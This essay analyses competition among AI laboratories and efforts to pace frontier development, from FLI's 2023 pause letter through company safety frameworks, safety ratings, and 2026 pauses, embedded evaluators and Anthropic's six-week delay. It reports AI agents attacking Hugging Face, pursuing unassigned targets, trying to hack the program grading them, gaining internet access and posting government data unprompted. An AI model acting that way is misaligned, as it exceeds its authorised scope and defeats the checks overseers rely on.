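The Future of Life Institute had earlier asked developers to take care, but on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, it published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to develop shared safety protocols. The institute also called on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories did not act quickly.

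FLI's letter cited the Asilomar AI Principles, as Blue and Hogan point out, but quoted the principle about planning for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources". This was a sensible choice even though FLI was complaining about a race, because the Race Avoidance principle allows racing and so could not have supported a halt.

No laboratory paused in response to FLI's letter. Felstead thinks this is because none could be confident that the others would follow. Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, had registered a new AI company in the month it was published. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the company may have been doing, for its own reasons, part of what FLI asked. He also criticised the letter, and OpenAI carried on with other work.

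Some developers thought a pause was a bad idea. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a serious objection to pausing for research, but a less convincing one to pausing to agree on common tests or set up outside auditing, since the companies could have started on both with the models they had. The view also suited his company, which was trying to catch up with OpenAI.

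### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety rules cover what they may do if a competitor is careless. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities OpenAI tests for and the safeguards they require. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

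Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, after a new model called Astra came close to the critical threshold for hacking ability.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in its October 2024 version. If a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, but it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and TIME reported that the company now promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The condition makes some sense, because a company that is well ahead can delay without falling behind. But if two companies follow this rule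 and each believes the other is leading, neither has to delay.

The usual argument for these clauses, that one company's caution achieves little once a rival has done the damage, applies to misuse but not to accidents. If a competitor's chatbot will give anyone the recipe for a poison, OpenAI protects few people by making its own refuse. But when the danger is an accident, two badly guarded systems are more dangerous than one. If each independently has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, adding the second raises the overall chance to 36%.

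A clause of this kind could also discourage rivals from loosening their safeguards. In the original example of two companies, B makes $65 million by skipping its tests while A goes on testing. If B knows that A will follow, it should expect only $35 million, so it would do better to keep testing alongside A and make $50 million. But A has to notice and respond before B wins the market, and if the threat fails and A follows through, the public ends up with two untested products.

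In FLI's AI Safety Index, outside experts grade the companies' safety practices, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. Musk's xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba) got a D or D-minus. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep extremely capable AI under control.

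The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns for binding regulation and also decides what the index covers, so a low grade can partly reflect a disagreement with FLI over what companies should do. The order of the companies is more useful than their letter grades because the panel judged them all by the same criteria. The wide gap between the top three and the rest suggests that there was still no common standard nearly nine years after Asilomar. The December grades predate the pauses of 2026, and FLI announced a newer edition of the index in its August 2026 newsletter.

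### Pauses and appeals in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow or temporarily pause development if other leading developers did the same in a way it could verify. It thought that pausing alone would change which developer was ahead without giving the world a better way to decide what to build.

A few weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models. Amodei described a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the program grading their work. The economic damage was minimal, but he feared that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted every leading company to act as if the incident had been its own.

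More than 1,000 employees of rival companies then signed a joint letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. Reece (2026), who quoted it on 28 July, listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among their employers. The signatories thought the world might need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. They asked for the ability to slow down later, a smaller request than FLI's pause in 2023. OpenAI replied that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

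The letter is stronger evidence of a shared culture than most corporate promises, because the signatories publicly asked for something that could cost their own employers money. Avin had predicted in 2017 that researchers could use their scarcity to make demands about openness, and the signatories used the same bargaining power to try to influence speed.

OpenAI did slow down. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. For two weeks, according to Axios, the company paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that it had also moved resources towards safety. The new monitoring added about 20% to OpenAI's computing costs, according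 to Constantin.

OpenAI stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it did so because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. News of the halt came just after OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. In one case, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the earlier halt to July rather than August, but agrees that this was the second in three months.

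Both pauses followed failures, so they show OpenAI repairing its precautions more than refusing to cut corners in the first place. Neither involved an agreement with a rival. Still, OpenAI stopped some of its most important work twice in a few months and remained one of the leading developers. Musk's 2017 warning about companies that don't race did not apply, at least to short pauses.

Amodei's September essay proposed slowing down in three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Then developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. According to Karpf, Altman and Musk both responded favourably, which the emails of 2017 gave little reason to expect.

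Karpf objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while it led the race. The leading company has an obvious interest in a limit that also binds its rivals. But the government was not offering to impose one. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers, but Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

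OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. OpenAI later proposed shared limits on how far AI could exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, and the first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. This comes close to supplying the safety standards that the fifth principle left undefined, but the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit lies or how a developer would pass the check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

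### Evaluators inside the companies

The first step of Amodei's plan went ahead quickly. On 15 October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI, access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

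These arrangements provide some of the assurance that the Asilomar AI Principles lacked. In the example of two companies, A would like to know whether B is really testing its product, but neither wants to show the other its secrets. An evaluator who works in both companies can check without passing the secrets on. Fudenberg and Koh thought this kind of monitoring could help firms hold back. But the evaluators can only report what they see. They cannot stop a launch, and a redaction could hide the detail a rival most needs to know.

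Anthropic hopes to spread such practices through what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a precaution is workable and others copy it to avoid looking worse. He described one way this happens in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. The timing of the two evaluator announcements fits this account, though two alarming incidents had also given OpenAI a reason to act.

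This is competition on safety rather than cooperation, and it may work where rivals don't trust each other enough to make an agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He argues that if its safety practices are still inadequate, copying them does little to make up for a faster race. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place. Amodei's recruits suggest that it could, since people who choose an employer for its safety practices don't need it to have the most capable model. But a company far behind would probably have less influence over customers and governments.

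### Six weeks or three days

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

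The AI Futures Project instead estimated how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues while it waits, and what it learns can go into the delayed training run. Both judgments may be right, since six weeks could erase a good part of Anthropic's lead while hardly changing when anyone builds a dangerous system.

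Amodei also said that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making AI more capable. If Anthropic kept doing this as AI took over more of the research, the same forecasters expect that the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. They expect the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and the forecasters are not neutral, because they want AI research paused as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China.

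The Race Avoidance principle is about whether teams do enough safety work, so the time by which a pause delays dangerous AI is also the wrong measure for it. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect a model that it would otherwise have trained with weaker security, it has avoided cutting a corner, even if dangerous AI arrives only three days later than it otherwise would. But Anthropic acted alone, and under the principle teams should act together. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said he could extend the delay if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January.
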